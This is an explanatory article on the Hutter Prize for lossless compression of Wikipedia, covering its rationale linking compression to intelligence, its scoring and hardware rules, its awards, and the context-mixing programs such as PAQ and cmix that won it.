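# The Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Wikipedia

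## Why Hutter pays for smaller copies of Wikipedia

The Hutter Prize is a contest in lossless compression of a fixed extract of English Wikipedia, which means encoding it in fewer bytes so that the exact original can be restored. Anyone who beats the previous record by at least 1% wins money in proportion to the improvement. Bowery (2006), in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, announced the contest on 6 August 2006 with a fund of 50,000 euros from Marcus Hutter, an artificial intelligence researcher then at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland. In 2020 Hutter made both the extract and the nominal fund ten times larger. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, his aim is to encourage intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

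Three people run the Hutter Prize under its *Pledge Agreement*. Hutter chairs the committee, settles disputes and is the main sponsor. Matt Mahoney, a data compression researcher, runs the competition. Jim Bowery, who had promoted technology prizes since the early 1990s, checks claims, handles publicity and looks for sponsors.

Bowery (2005) proposed the idea for the prize in *The C-Prize*, which asked an internet newsgroup to find the practical problems in a contest for the shortest program that prints out a large body of text. Mahoney replied that he had proposed almost the same thing to the US National Science Foundation a year earlier, with a $50,000 prize, and that the foundation would not fund it. Bowery first had in mind a terabyte of text from the web. Mahoney thought few people had the computing power for that and suggested about a gigabyte, and Bowery then proposed Wikipedia. Mahoney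 also brought up a theorem of Hutter's about ideal rational agents. Bowery thought it might persuade a philanthropist to fund the contest, and Hutter himself eventually did.

### The test file

The text comes from a dump of English Wikipedia dated 3 March 2006. Until 2020 the prize used enwik8, a file of the first 100 million bytes of the dump. It has since used enwik9, which contains the first billion bytes. Mahoney had argued for enwik9 from the start because, he said, a gigabyte is roughly the amount of language an adult has processed since birth. Hutter preferred enwik8 because people could work on it with ordinary home computers.

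Both files look quite different from a printed encyclopedia. In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney counts 243,426 article titles in enwik9, of which 85,560 are redirects to other titles. Each entry has an identification number, a timestamp and the name of the last contributor, and the articles are full of link brackets, tables and formatting codes. Near the middle, the file has a long run of articles on American towns, all in the same style, which someone appears to have generated automatically from census tables. These articles compress far better than the rest of the file.

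Hutter puts the mix at about 75% clean text and 25% "artificial" material such as tables, links and markup. Mahoney's cleaning of enwik8 gives a similar but slightly inflated figure. Removing markup, tables, punctuation and capital letters left 70 million of the 100 million bytes, and spelling out the digits as words raised the total to 74 million. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks compressors on enwik9, the common compression program gzip reduces the file to about 323 million bytes. The prize record of September 2024 is about 111 million.

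### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

*Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) divides every compressor into a model and a coder. The model estimates the probability of each possible next symbol, and the coder gives shorter codes to more likely symbols. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the best code for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Whenever a model doubles the probability it gives to the symbol that actually comes next, the compressed file shrinks by one bit.

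Arithmetic coding turns these fractional bit counts into a file by representing the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is "the", and the model gives "t" a probability of 1/4 as the first letter. The coder assigns "t" a quarter of the range, such as 0.5 to 0.75. If the model then gives "h" a probability of 1/2 after "t", the coder keeps half of that interval, from 0.5 to 0.625. If "e" has a probability of 1/2 after "th", the coder halves the interval again, keeping 0.5625 to 0.625. Every number in that last interval begins, in binary, with 0.1001, so the four digits 1001 identify the word. The word therefore takes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, compared with 24 bits for three letters stored at the usual 8 bits each. If the model had given "t" a probability of 1/2, three bits would have been enough.

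The decoder runs an identical model. It finds the letter whose stretch contains the number, writes down that letter, updates the model and repeats. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes the same arrangement with people. One person guesses a passage letter by letter, and someone notes only the letters guessed wrongly. A "mathematically" identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from those notes.

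The compressed length of a text is almost exactly the sum of −log₂ p over its symbols, where p is the probability the compressor's model gave each symbol given the preceding text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) identifies this sum with cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), which Hutter co-authored, concludes that the usual training objective for language models is already maximum compression. None of this is disputed. When Bowery presented the link between compression and prediction as a breakthrough in 2006, Ted Dunning was the first to reply, saying that statisticians had known it for decades.

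### From compression to intelligence

Hutter adds an argument connecting file size to intelligence. He makes it in the Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, and some of its premises are stronger than others.

First, whoever compresses better predicts better. Hutter's example is a sequence of 1,000 digits beginning 14159. Someone who recognises the decimals of pi can shorten the list and predict the next digit, while someone who sees no pattern can do neither. Mahoney notes that a million digits of pi take 415,241 bytes if a model treats every digit as equally likely, but that programs as short as 52 bytes can print them.

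A program that simply stored the million digits would reproduce them perfectly but could not predict the next one. Hutter therefore adds the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with its help, relying on a result from statistics that the model with the smallest total gives the best predictions of future data. This is why the prize counts the size of the program as well as the size of the compressed file.

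The next claim is that good prediction is necessary for good action. Hutter informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he can support the claim with the theorem that had impressed Bowery. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* describes an agent that exchanges messages with an unknown environment and collects rewards from it. According to the theorem, the agent does best if it always assumes that the environment is running the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Hutter calls this ideal agent AIXI. Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, and the restricted version that a computer could run takes exponential time. Mahoney told Bowery in 2005 that he saw little wrong with the proof, but that it was an open question whether the theorem meant anything. To find it meaningful,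 he said, one has to accept that such an agent is a good model of human behaviour and that a computer could in principle simulate the universe.

The third premise is that Wikipedia is a fair sample of human knowledge. Hutter estimates that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. Mahoney answers the objection that much knowledge comes through the senses by pointing out that a blind person can tell you the sky is blue, having heard it from others. He doubts there is any knowledge that a person can demonstrate in words but could not have learned through words.

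Hutter concludes from these that a program which compresses Wikipedia better than its predecessors is likely to be smarter. He illustrates this with a passage from an article on HTML and XML, two languages for marking up documents, with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English can only match patterns, and may guess that the two gaps before "documents" are "HTML" and "XML" because those words appear before "documents" earlier on. A reader who knows English can also fill in "represented", which requires knowing conjugation, and "two", which requires counting the kinds of reference listed later in the sentence. Only someone who knows markup languages will fill in "attribute values" or guess that the first missing word is "SGML". Each layer of understanding reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text. A model needs one bit to encode "two" if it gives the word a probability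 of one half, and about ten bits if it gives it one chance in a thousand.

David Kinny, one of the first to answer Bowery's announcement, argued that a purely statistical program that ignored meaning would win, because knowledge of meaning only adds to the program's size. Mahoney replied that the meaning of words, at least for a system without senses, is itself statistical. If "moon" occurs near "star" and "star" near "night", a program can infer that "night" will occur near "moon" without having seen the two together. On this view, a program that predicts text well enough cannot ignore meaning.

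Kinny's second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a program specialised for one file will beat a more general program on that file despite being plainly less intelligent. Hutter predicts in reply that hand-written rules will improve compression only so much, and that programs that learn the rules from the data will win and will compress other texts well too. That may be so, but it does not follow from the theorem, which describes a perfect compressor of everything an agent has observed. The theorem does not rank imperfect compressors on a single file, where a 1% gain could come from a better grasp of English or from a better model of timestamps. Hutter's conclusion, which he qualifies with "likely", therefore depends on his prediction as well as the theorem. Whether the programs did become smarter has to be judged from the contest's record. The recent critique *Towards a Better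 Hutter Prize* accepts the theory but finds that the contest has had almost no influence on mainstream AI.

### How small the file could get

The theoretical limit is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nobody can compute this number, and Mahoney gives a short proof. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. Then a brief program could use it to run through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that brief program is itself far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string it prints must have a complexity below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Contestants can therefore only lower an upper bound, and no one would know if one of them reached the limit. Hutter points out that the limit might be only a few kilobytes if the universe runs on simple computable laws, because a program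 could simulate the universe and then locate enwik9 inside it.

Human performance is a more practical yardstick. In experiments Shannon published in 1951, subjects guessed a text one character at a time, from an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. When a subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From these counts, Shannon calculated a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because the counts don't measure confidence. A subject whose first guess was right may have been 99% sure or 40% sure, and these imply very different code lengths.

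Hutter quotes 75 million bytes as what humans might achieve on enwik9, which assumes 0.6 bits for each of its billion characters. That rate is the bottom of Shannon's range. Mahoney simulated Shannon's game with known models and put the true value near 1 bit, which would mean 125 million bytes, and the prize record is already below that. Shannon's subjects also read ordinary prose without capitals or punctuation, whereas enwik9 is raw Wikipedia text. This difference may matter less than one would expect, because Mahoney found that the best compressors shrink cleaned and raw Wikipedia text by nearly the same ratio, usually within 3%. But he tested programs, and when he last revised his rationale in 2009, no one had measured how well people predict enwik9.

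Shannon's experiments also may not have reached the lower limit on the entropy of English. He concluded that extra context stops helping after about 100 letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeats his guessing game with language models and finds structure over much longer distances, with some characters becoming nearly certain far into a text.

### Whether the copy has to be exact

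One objection to the lossless rule, raised within days of the launch and repeated since, is that human brains keep the gist of a text rather than its exact words. A test of verbatim reproduction therefore seems to reward the wrong skill. Hutter replies that the contest is about building rational intelligences, not imitating the brain. Mahoney adds that people are bad at the task because a decoder must reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, and neurons are too noisy to give the same probabilities twice. A person can thus have an excellent model of English and still be unable to compress text with it. This answers the objection to the prize's logic, but Mahoney openly accepts that, although compression may imply intelligence, a very capable system could still do badly in the contest.

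The other objection is that exact coding wastes effort on noise. Steve Richfield complained in 2006 that the rules would disqualify a program for correcting grammatical errors, even though the prize should promote that kind of understanding. Hutter replies in the Hutter Prize FAQ that Wikipedia contains few errors and that some apparent noise carries information. For example, a writer who types "y" for "z" may be using a German keyboard, and such slips may be correlated with certain subjects. A program can also work on a corrected text internally and restore the errors at the end from a short table. Finally, the noise affects all contestants equally.

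If a contributor's identification number is purely random and no model can predict it, it adds the same number of bits to every entry and cannot change the ranking. Such data does make improvement harder to show, because the prize pays by percentage of the total size, and incompressible bytes increase that total. Much of the clutter in enwik9 is partly predictable, however, so an entrant can improve by predicting it better without understanding the articles any better. Storing errors in a separate table works well for typing mistakes because they are rare. It would not help a program that summarised or reworded the text, because the table would then have to hold most of the original wording.

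Kinny wanted the contest to accept a fair paraphrase. Mahoney estimates that this would save little, because if there are 1,000 ways to phrase a sentence, specifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. But at the 2024 record's rate of roughly 0.9 bits per character, a 100-character sentence takes about 90 bits, so the choice of wording would account for a ninth of it, many times the 1% improvement needed to win. Mahoney's stronger objection is that someone would have to decide whether each paraphrase was fair, and the contest would lose the objective score that was the reason for choosing compression.

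## How entries are scored, limited and paid

The score that decides the contest is the total size, S, in bytes. An entrant submits a compressor, which takes enwik9 as its input and produces a self-extracting archive: a program that contains the compressed data and recreates the original file when someone runs it. Under the Hutter Prize rules, both programs count:

S = size of compressor + size of self-extracting archive

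Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's program fx2-cmix set the September 2024 record with an S of 110,793,128 bytes. Mahoney's benchmark, which leaves out the compressor, lists the archive at 110,351,665 bytes, so the compressor accounts for the remaining 441,463 bytes.

Entrants may also submit the decompressor and the compressed data as separate files. The formula is then:

S = size of compressor + 2 × size of decompressor + size of compressed data

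The factor of two makes the two routes equivalent, because a compressor that writes a self-extracting archive has to carry one copy of the decompressor and the archive contains another. The rules allow a factor of one if a single program both compresses and decompresses. The starting record for enwik9, set by the program phda9, matches the formula with the factor of two. Mahoney lists its compressed data at 116,544,849 bytes and its decompressor at 42,944. Adding the program's size three times, once as compressor and twice as decompressor, gives exactly the starting record of 116,673,681 bytes.

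The programs must run on Windows or Linux without a network connection, external files or dictionaries. They need only work on enwik9. The length of any command-line options they need is added to S.

### From submission to payment

Along with the files, an entrant submits running times, memory use, a description of the test machine and a document explaining the ideas behind the program. The public then has at least 30 days to comment while the committee checks the entry. If entrants beat their own record within 30 days, the older entry counts as withdrawn. In August and September 2006, Alexander Rhatushnyak submitted six versions of his program in just over five weeks. The first improved on the starting record by 2.6% and the last by 6.8%, and he received a single award of €3,416. Two other entries failed that August. Rudi Cilibrasi's program improved on the record by only 0.9%, and Dmitry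 Shkarin's improved on it by 1.5% but exceeded the memory limit by using 1,650 MB.

Checking an entry takes days. Mahoney (2021), in *Re: HKCP Time*, reported that Knoll's earlier program cmix-hp took 52 hours and 21 minutes to compress and 52 hours and 14 minutes to decompress on a laptop. The result can also depend on the machine. Bowery (2024), in *Guidance for new contestants*, wrote that every winning program since 2021 had crashed on his AMD computer because of a compiler bug. He added that a program's length changes slightly with the processor it is compiled for, which can alter the payout. He advised entrants to rent a Google machine so that anyone could rent an identical one.

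A program that runs may still fail to decode, because the decoder has to repeat the encoder's arithmetic exactly. *cmix-obias*, a submission that was online in August 2026, uses processor instructions that return approximate reciprocals, and different chip designs may approximate them differently. The submission includes a three-second test that checks whether a processor gives the right values.

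In August 2026 Bowery began testing software to help the judges. The tool, described in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026), rebuilds an entry, runs it in isolation from the rest of the computer, enforces the resource limits and proposes a score for people to review. One of his reasons for it was a "30x increase in rate of entries". He said the tool was not a new rule, and he hoped it would save the committee from having to make contestants rent cloud computers.

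Winners must publish documented source code under an open-source licence before Hutter pays them. He has the final say on whether an entry is a record and how much it earns, and winners cannot legally enforce payment. But the Hutter Prize pledge form legally binds any donor who signs it. So far, Hutter is the only sponsor listed for any award. Orav and Knoll's entry is dated 3 September 2024, and according to *fx2-cmix* they won the prize on 8 October.

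### Why the program's size counts

The decompressor's size counts toward the score. Otherwise, anyone could win with a one-gigabyte decompressor that contained enwik9 and printed it out, with zero bytes of compressed data. A language model trained in advance on Wikipedia could do something similar less obviously, because its weights (the numbers set during training) can store much of the text.

Hutter's rule of adding the length of the model to the length of the encoded data deals with both cases. If X is the file and M is the model, the total in bits is:

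log₂(1/P(X|M)) + C(M)

P(X|M) is the probability the model gives to the whole file, so the first term is the length of the compressed data. C(M) is the length of the model. Statisticians call the sum a two-part code. Good models fall between two extremes. One is a model that gives enwik9 a probability of 1, which reduces the first term to zero, but it has to contain the whole file in some form, so C(M) is as large as any ordinary compressed copy. The other is a model that treats every possible file of that length as equally likely, which takes almost no space to describe but leaves the first term at 8 billion bits.

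Hutter argues in the Hutter Prize FAQ that program size and compressed data size need equal weight in the score. If a byte of program counted as only half a byte, an entrant could move all 110 MB of compressed data into the program and almost halve the score without predicting anything better. In practice, the prize departs from equal weighting by counting some program bytes more than once. A hand-made table of words that both the compressor and the decompressor use adds two or three times its size to the score, because each copy counts. Hutter considers this an advantage because he wants entrants to write short programs that build such tables from enwik9.

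The compressor's size now counts toward the score, although it did not in the enwik8 contest and the compressor is not needed to restore the file. Hutter gives two main reasons for including the compressor. It has to discover the regularities in the text, which he considers at least as important for AI as prediction. Running it within fixed limits also prevents entrants from compressing the file by hand or on a supercomputer and submitting only the result. If its size did not count, an entrant could get around those limits by preparing an archive elsewhere and putting it inside a "compressor" that ignored its input and wrote the archive out. Under the present formula, that archive would count twice, once as part of the compressor and once as its output.

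Under this scoring, people can gain only a little by making their code short and unreadable. The fx2-cmix compressor makes up 0.4% of the total, and even if the archive contains a second copy of the same size, removing both would save only 0.8%, less than the 1% an entrant needs.

### Learning the weights while decoding

Charging for the model seems to rule out large neural networks, whose weights can take up more space than the compressed text. Online learning avoids the problem by training the network on the file during compression. The compressor begins with an untrained network and repeats three steps:

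1. The network predicts the next piece of text.
2. The arithmetic coder encodes the actual text using that prediction.
3. The network adjusts its weights in light of the text it has just seen.

The decompressor starts with the same untrained network as the compressor and makes the same adjustments as it decodes, so the archive has to contain the training program but not the trained weights.

For example, an untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes needs eight bits to encode the first "u" after a "q". After the model has processed many such pairs, it may give "u" a probability of 0.99, and encoding the letter then takes about a seventieth of a bit. The decompressor has already decoded the same pairs, so it needs no stored rule about them. Memorising earlier text helps only if it improves the prediction of later text, because the model has to predict each piece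 before learning from it.

This method predicts poorly at the start, and the decompressor has to repeat all the training, which is why cmix-hp took as long to decompress enwik9 as to compress it.

Entrants can combine online learning with a small set of weights trained in advance. *cmix-obias* includes 23,002 bytes of these weights, which count towards its score. *tufazip* (He, 2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale, using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The network has 163 million weights, which would take up 163 MB even at one byte each. tufazip stores only 4.33 MB of starting weights from a smaller network, and the full network learns as it processes the file. The total came to 105,388,353 bytes, about 5% below the prize record. But tufazip was entered in Mahoney's benchmark, which has no hardware limits. According to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia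 losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026), it needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are specialised AI chips, and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

### Limits on time and hardware

To qualify for the prize, each program must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test, so a machine with half the score gets twice as long. One of the committee's test machines is a Lenovo laptop with a single-core score of about 1,427, which gives a limit of 49 hours for compression and another 49 for decompression. The FAQ still refers to 100 hours, but under the current formula that limit applies to a machine with a score of 700. Programs may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and may not use a GPU.

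Orav's *fx-cmix*, which won in February 2024, keeps part of its working memory on disk to stay below the 10 GB memory limit. This slows the program, and writing so much data can shorten the drive's life. In the 2021 test of cmix-hp, the compressor and archive added up to 113,988,674 bytes, 1.2% smaller than the record at the time. But the test took 52 hours on Mahoney's laptop, which had the same type of processor as the committee's Lenovo, and that would be about three hours over the present limit. The list of winners does not include cmix-hp.

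Hutter set the limits mainly so that people could compete on a computer they can afford. One of the most successful early contestants had to cycle about 8 km to reach a machine with 512 MB of memory, and usually tested his ideas on a 5 MB piece of enwik8. Hutter supposes that half of 10,000 potential participants would each have to spend €100 on memory. Together they would spend €500,000, as much as the entire nominal fund. Development also takes many trial runs, and at 100 hours each these are already too slow for most researchers.

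He also wants to reward better algorithms rather than more computing power, which improves compression even when the algorithm stays the same. With unlimited time, a program could in principle search all possible programs for the shortest one that prints enwik9. Hutter considered penalising slow programs instead of setting a fixed limit. The natural penalty in theory is one bit for every doubling of the running time, but the penalty for a program that took 30 days would then be only 21 bits, less than three bytes, larger than for one that took a second. He excludes GPUs mainly because they favour algorithms that apply the same operation to many numbers at once.

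### The tenfold enlargement of 2020

Bowery (2020) announced the larger contest in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* on 21 February 2020. The file size, the prize fund, and the limits on time, memory and disk space all increased tenfold.

| | From 2006 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Test file | enwik8, 100 million bytes | enwik9, 1 billion bytes |
| Nominal fund | €50,000 | €500,000 |
| Time limit | About 10 hours | 100 hours, later 70,000/T |
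| Memory | About 1 GB | 10 GB |
| Programs that count towards S | Decompressor | Compressor and decompressor |
| Source code | Optional | Required before payment |

By 2020 ordinary computers could handle the larger file, enwik9, and Hutter could afford larger prizes. He also wanted the longer text because language models had recently made great progress by training on billions of words, and he thought human-level understanding might be possible only with a text as long as enwik9. He expected contestants to keep doing most of their testing on enwik8 or smaller files and to use enwik9 for final adjustments.

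The source code rule was a response to Rhatushnyak's four wins in a row. Hutter says that the winners up to 2017 did not release their code, which made Rhatushnyak hard to beat and risked losing his ideas. This may not be true of all of them, because Slashdot's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* described his 2007 winning entry, paq8hp12, as open source. The FAQ still lists the source code of phda9, his last winning entry and the basis of the starting record for enwik9, as unreleased. Contestants can now build on the code of every winning entry since 2021 if they credit the authors.

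### What a record earns

The award depends on the previous record, L, and the new total size, S:

Award = €500,000 × (L − S)/L

In July 2023 Saurabh Kumar reduced the record from 115,352,938 to 114,156,155 bytes. The difference is 1,196,783 bytes, or 1.0375% of the old record, and 1.0375% of €500,000 is €5,187. He cleared the 1% threshold by about 43,000 bytes. His total then became the new L. The next winner after fx2-cmix will need a total below 109,685,197 bytes, a saving of about 1.1 million bytes, for a minimum award of €5,000. The committee does not always follow the formula exactly. The sizes for fx2-cmix give €7,929, but it won €7,950, which is what the formula gives if the improvement is first rounded to 1.59%.

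The €500,000 is a multiplier for calculating awards, which do not reduce it. The pledge form describes the fund as "virtual" because donors pay winners directly. If every new record were exactly 1% smaller than the last, paying out €500,000 would take 100 records and bring the record down to about 43 MB, far below the 75 MB that Hutter suggests humans might achieve. He estimates that reaching 75 MB would pay about €223,000 in total. Larger steps could in theory earn more than the whole fund, since someone who halved the record three times would receive €750,000. Hutter considers an improvement of at most 1% a year realistic, whereas the prediction in the original pledge form was 3%.

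After nobody had beaten the starting record on enwik9 for nearly a year, Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day from 1 January 2021, or about 1.5% a year. He did it gradually so that the first person to notice would not win at once. Artemiy Margaritov's entry of 31 May was 1.13% below the original record and would have qualified without the relaxation, but Hutter still added the relaxation to Margaritov's award.

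The sources disagree on how much Margaritov received. The FAQ gives €8,260, while the prize page gives €9,000, as did Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner* at the time. The lower figure matches the minimum award of €5,000 plus 150 days of relaxation at the FAQ's rate of €21.73 a day. But Margaritov's actual improvement was worth €5,660, and adding the same bonus gives about €8,920, close to €9,000.

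With the higher figure, the eight awards listed on the Hutter Prize page add up to €37,895, with €8,847 for enwik8 and €29,048 for enwik9. In June 2026 the page's headline total was still €29,945, which leaves out the €7,950 for fx2-cmix.

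## The winners and how their programs work

By the end of April 2026, the Hutter Prize page listed eight awards to five people, all for programs that use context mixing. A context-mixing program runs many small models at once, each of which predicts the next bit of the file from a different part of the preceding text. The program combines the predictions using weights that it adjusts after every bit, and an arithmetic coder encodes the bit using the combined probability. The winning programs differ in which models they include, how they prepare the text for them, and how they fit within the limits on time and memory.

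### How context mixing works

Most of the models are tables of statistics. Each uses some feature of the preceding text as its context and records which bits have followed that context so far. One model may use the last three bytes and another the last six. A word model uses only the letters of the current word, ignoring capitals, and perhaps the word before it. For text laid out in a table, the column number can be a better guide than the preceding characters. A match model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last few bytes and predicts that the same text will follow again. In ZPAQ, a relative of PAQ that Mahoney published in 2009, a match of L bytes gives the predicted bit a probability of 1 − 1/(8L), which is 99.4% after 20 matching bytes.

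Combining the forecasts is harder. In Mahoney's example, someone may know how likely a car accident is in the dark and how likely one is in the rain, but probability theory does not determine how likely one is when it is both dark and raining. Intuitively, the two effects should add up, and a confident forecast should count for more than an unsure one.

Since December 2005, PAQ programs have combined their models' forecasts by first converting each forecast p, the probability that the next bit is a 1, into ln(p/(1 − p)). A forecast of 0.5 becomes 0 and has no influence, while 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The program multiplies each converted forecast by that model's weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum, x, back into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

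Suppose one model forecasts 0.9 with a weight of 0.7, and another forecasts 0.6 with a weight of 0.5. The sum is 0.7 × 2.197 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 1.741, which gives a combined probability of about 0.85. Encoding the next bit then takes 0.23 bits if it is a 1 and 2.7 bits if it is a 0. The weights need not add up to 1, so models that agree can produce a combined probability further from 0.5 than any of their individual forecasts. For example, two forecasts of 0.9 with the same weights combine to 0.93.

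Once the program knows the bit, it updates every weight:

new weight = old weight + λ × (y − p) × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Here y is the actual bit, p is the combined forecast, pᵢ is model i's forecast, and λ is a learning rate, typically about 0.01. If the bit in the example is a 1, the weights rise from 0.7 to 0.7033 and from 0.5 to 0.5006. If it is a 0, they fall to 0.681 and 0.497. The first model's weight changes more in both cases because its forecast was stronger. Mahoney points out that the mixer is essentially a small neural network, and that this rule trains it directly to shorten the compressed file.

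A single set of weights would work poorly on a file that switches between prose, tables and link lists, so PAQ programs can keep many sets and choose one based on, for example, the previous byte. A further stage corrects consistent errors in the mixer's forecasts. If the mixer keeps forecasting an 85% chance of a 1 in a certain context, but the bit is a 1 90% of the time, this stage learns to raise the forecast.

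### PAQ, cmix and the preparation of the text

Mahoney released the first PAQ in 2002 with fixed weights. He and others added adjustable weights in 2003 and the present mixing formula in 2005. Between PAQ1 and paq8f, these and other changes reduced the compressed size of the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 test files, by 15%, while the running time rose about twelvefold. Paq8f, the February 2006 version, became the prize's starting record. Because PAQ was open source, other programmers produced dozens of variants. One was Alexander Rhatushnyak's PAQAR of 2004, which greatly increased the number of mixers and correction stages. It compressed the Calgary files 7% smaller than PAQ6 did but took four times as long. PAQAR became the basis of several winning entries in an earlier contest on those files.

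Przemyslaw Skibinski added a dictionary to PAQ in 2005. Before compression, his program replaced words in the text with codes of one to three bytes. PAQ's models could have learned the words without a dictionary, but the codes leave fewer bits to predict and allow a context of a few bytes to cover several words instead of part of one. On the Calgary files, the output of his last version was about 7% smaller than that of PAQ7, on which he had based it. That figure overstates the gain because it leaves out the dictionary, which prize entrants have to keep small. Byron Knoll's cmix compresses its own dictionary from 465,211 bytes to about 90,000.

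Knoll released cmix in April 2014. According to Mahoney, it started from the code of two PAQ programs and added more context models and more layers of mixers. Knoll was aiming for the smallest files, however much time and memory that took, and *CMIX* recommends at least 32 GB of memory. The prize allows 10 GB, so entrants have had to cut cmix down.

In November 2016 Knoll added a small LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to cmix. It reads the text in order and carries forward a set of numbers that summarise what it has read, so it can pick up patterns that do not depend on an exact repetition of earlier bytes. This release compressed enwik9 to a file 1.0% smaller than the previous release did, but took about 50% longer. An LSTM does much worse on its own, and lstm-compress, a program that relies on one, needs 174 million bytes for enwik9, compared with 122 million for that version of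 cmix. The network helps the mixture because it makes different mistakes from the tables.

### Rhatushnyak's four wins on enwik8

The prize page gives the following sizes and awards. The two starting records earned nothing.

| Date | Author | Program | Total size (bytes) | Gain | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| March 2006 | Matt Mahoney | paq8f | 18,324,887 | – | – |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
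| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 4.2% | €2,085 |
| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 1.8 | 116,673,681 | – | – |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | STARLIT | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
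| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.0% | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.4% | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.6% | €7,950 |

Rhatushnyak reduced the total for enwik8 by 16.6% in eleven years. A dictionary makes the decompressor larger but can make the compressed data smaller. In his first entry, in August 2006, the decompressor was 209,000 bytes larger than Mahoney's, presumably in large part because of the word list, but the compressed data was 692,000 bytes smaller. He then improved both parts, cutting the decompressor from 244,224 bytes to 99,696 in 2007 and 16,720 in 2009. Of the 532,000 bytes he saved between his second and third wins, 83,000 came from the smaller decompressor and the rest from better compression.

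He was probably also the contestant who had to cycle 8 km to a computer with enough memory, since nobody else won the prize before 2021. By 2017 he could use much faster hardware. The Hutter Prize page estimates running times up to 2010 for a 2 GHz Pentium 4 and those since 2017 for a 2.7 GHz Intel i7. By these estimates, decomp8 took about nine hours and phda9 about five, but the i7 can do far more computation in five hours than the Pentium 4 can in nine. Some of the 4.2% gain in 2017 may therefore be due to eight years of progress in chips.

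Rhatushnyak did not release the source code of phda9, but his earlier ideas reached his successors through cmix. Knoll built cmix from two programs, one of which was paq8hp12any, a variant of Rhatushnyak's 2007 winner. Every winner on enwik9 has built on cmix.

### Four awards on enwik9

Part of the progress on enwik9 since 2019 has come from using more of the time and memory that the rules allow. The program that set the starting record, phda9, ran for about 23 hours and used 6.3 GB of memory, while the prize page lists STARLIT at about 50 hours and 10 GB.

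Margaritov's main new idea in STARLIT was to reorder the articles so that similar ones are next to each other. The models give more weight to recent statistics than to old ones, so an article on a chemical element is easier to predict just after an article on another element than after one on a film star. Knoll adopted the method in version 19 of cmix, along with improvements from his own prize entry, cmix-hp. The total for enwik9 fell by 3.6% from the previous version, with no increase in running time. The compressed size of enwik8 changed by only 345 bytes, most likely because the new order is a fixed list of the articles in enwik9, which does not help with other files. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9, meaning that their advantage would not fully carry over to other text, and says that PAQ8 does not appear to have this problem.

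STARLIT exceeded the time limit, which was then 50,000/T hours rather than 70,000/T. In the email thread where Mahoney reported his timings, Hutter wrote that the program had taken 67 hours on a computer whose limit was 60 hours. He let it count "for this time, but probably not for future submissions".

In the same message he rejected Knoll's cmix-hp as too slow "by any measure" and asked Knoll to halve its running time. Knoll had taken STARLIT and enlarged its PPM model, which predicts the next byte from the longest string of preceding bytes that also appeared earlier. The enlarged model needed 21.4 GB, so Knoll kept it on disk to stay within 10 GB of memory.

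Kumar succeeded two years later with fast-cmix, a faster version of STARLIT and cmix-hp. Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* describes him as a developer for a trading fund in New York. His archive was 113,746,218 bytes, only 42,000 bytes smaller than the one the last version of cmix-hp produced in 2021. Nearly all of his reduction in size therefore came from Knoll's larger model, and his contribution was to make that model fast enough to qualify.

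It is harder to establish how much faster he made it. On Mahoney's laptop, fast-cmix took 53 hours to restore the file, slightly longer than cmix-hp, although it was running inside Windows and kept the processor busy only 88% of the time. It took 34 hours on Bowery's AMD desktop, and the prize page lists 43 hours.

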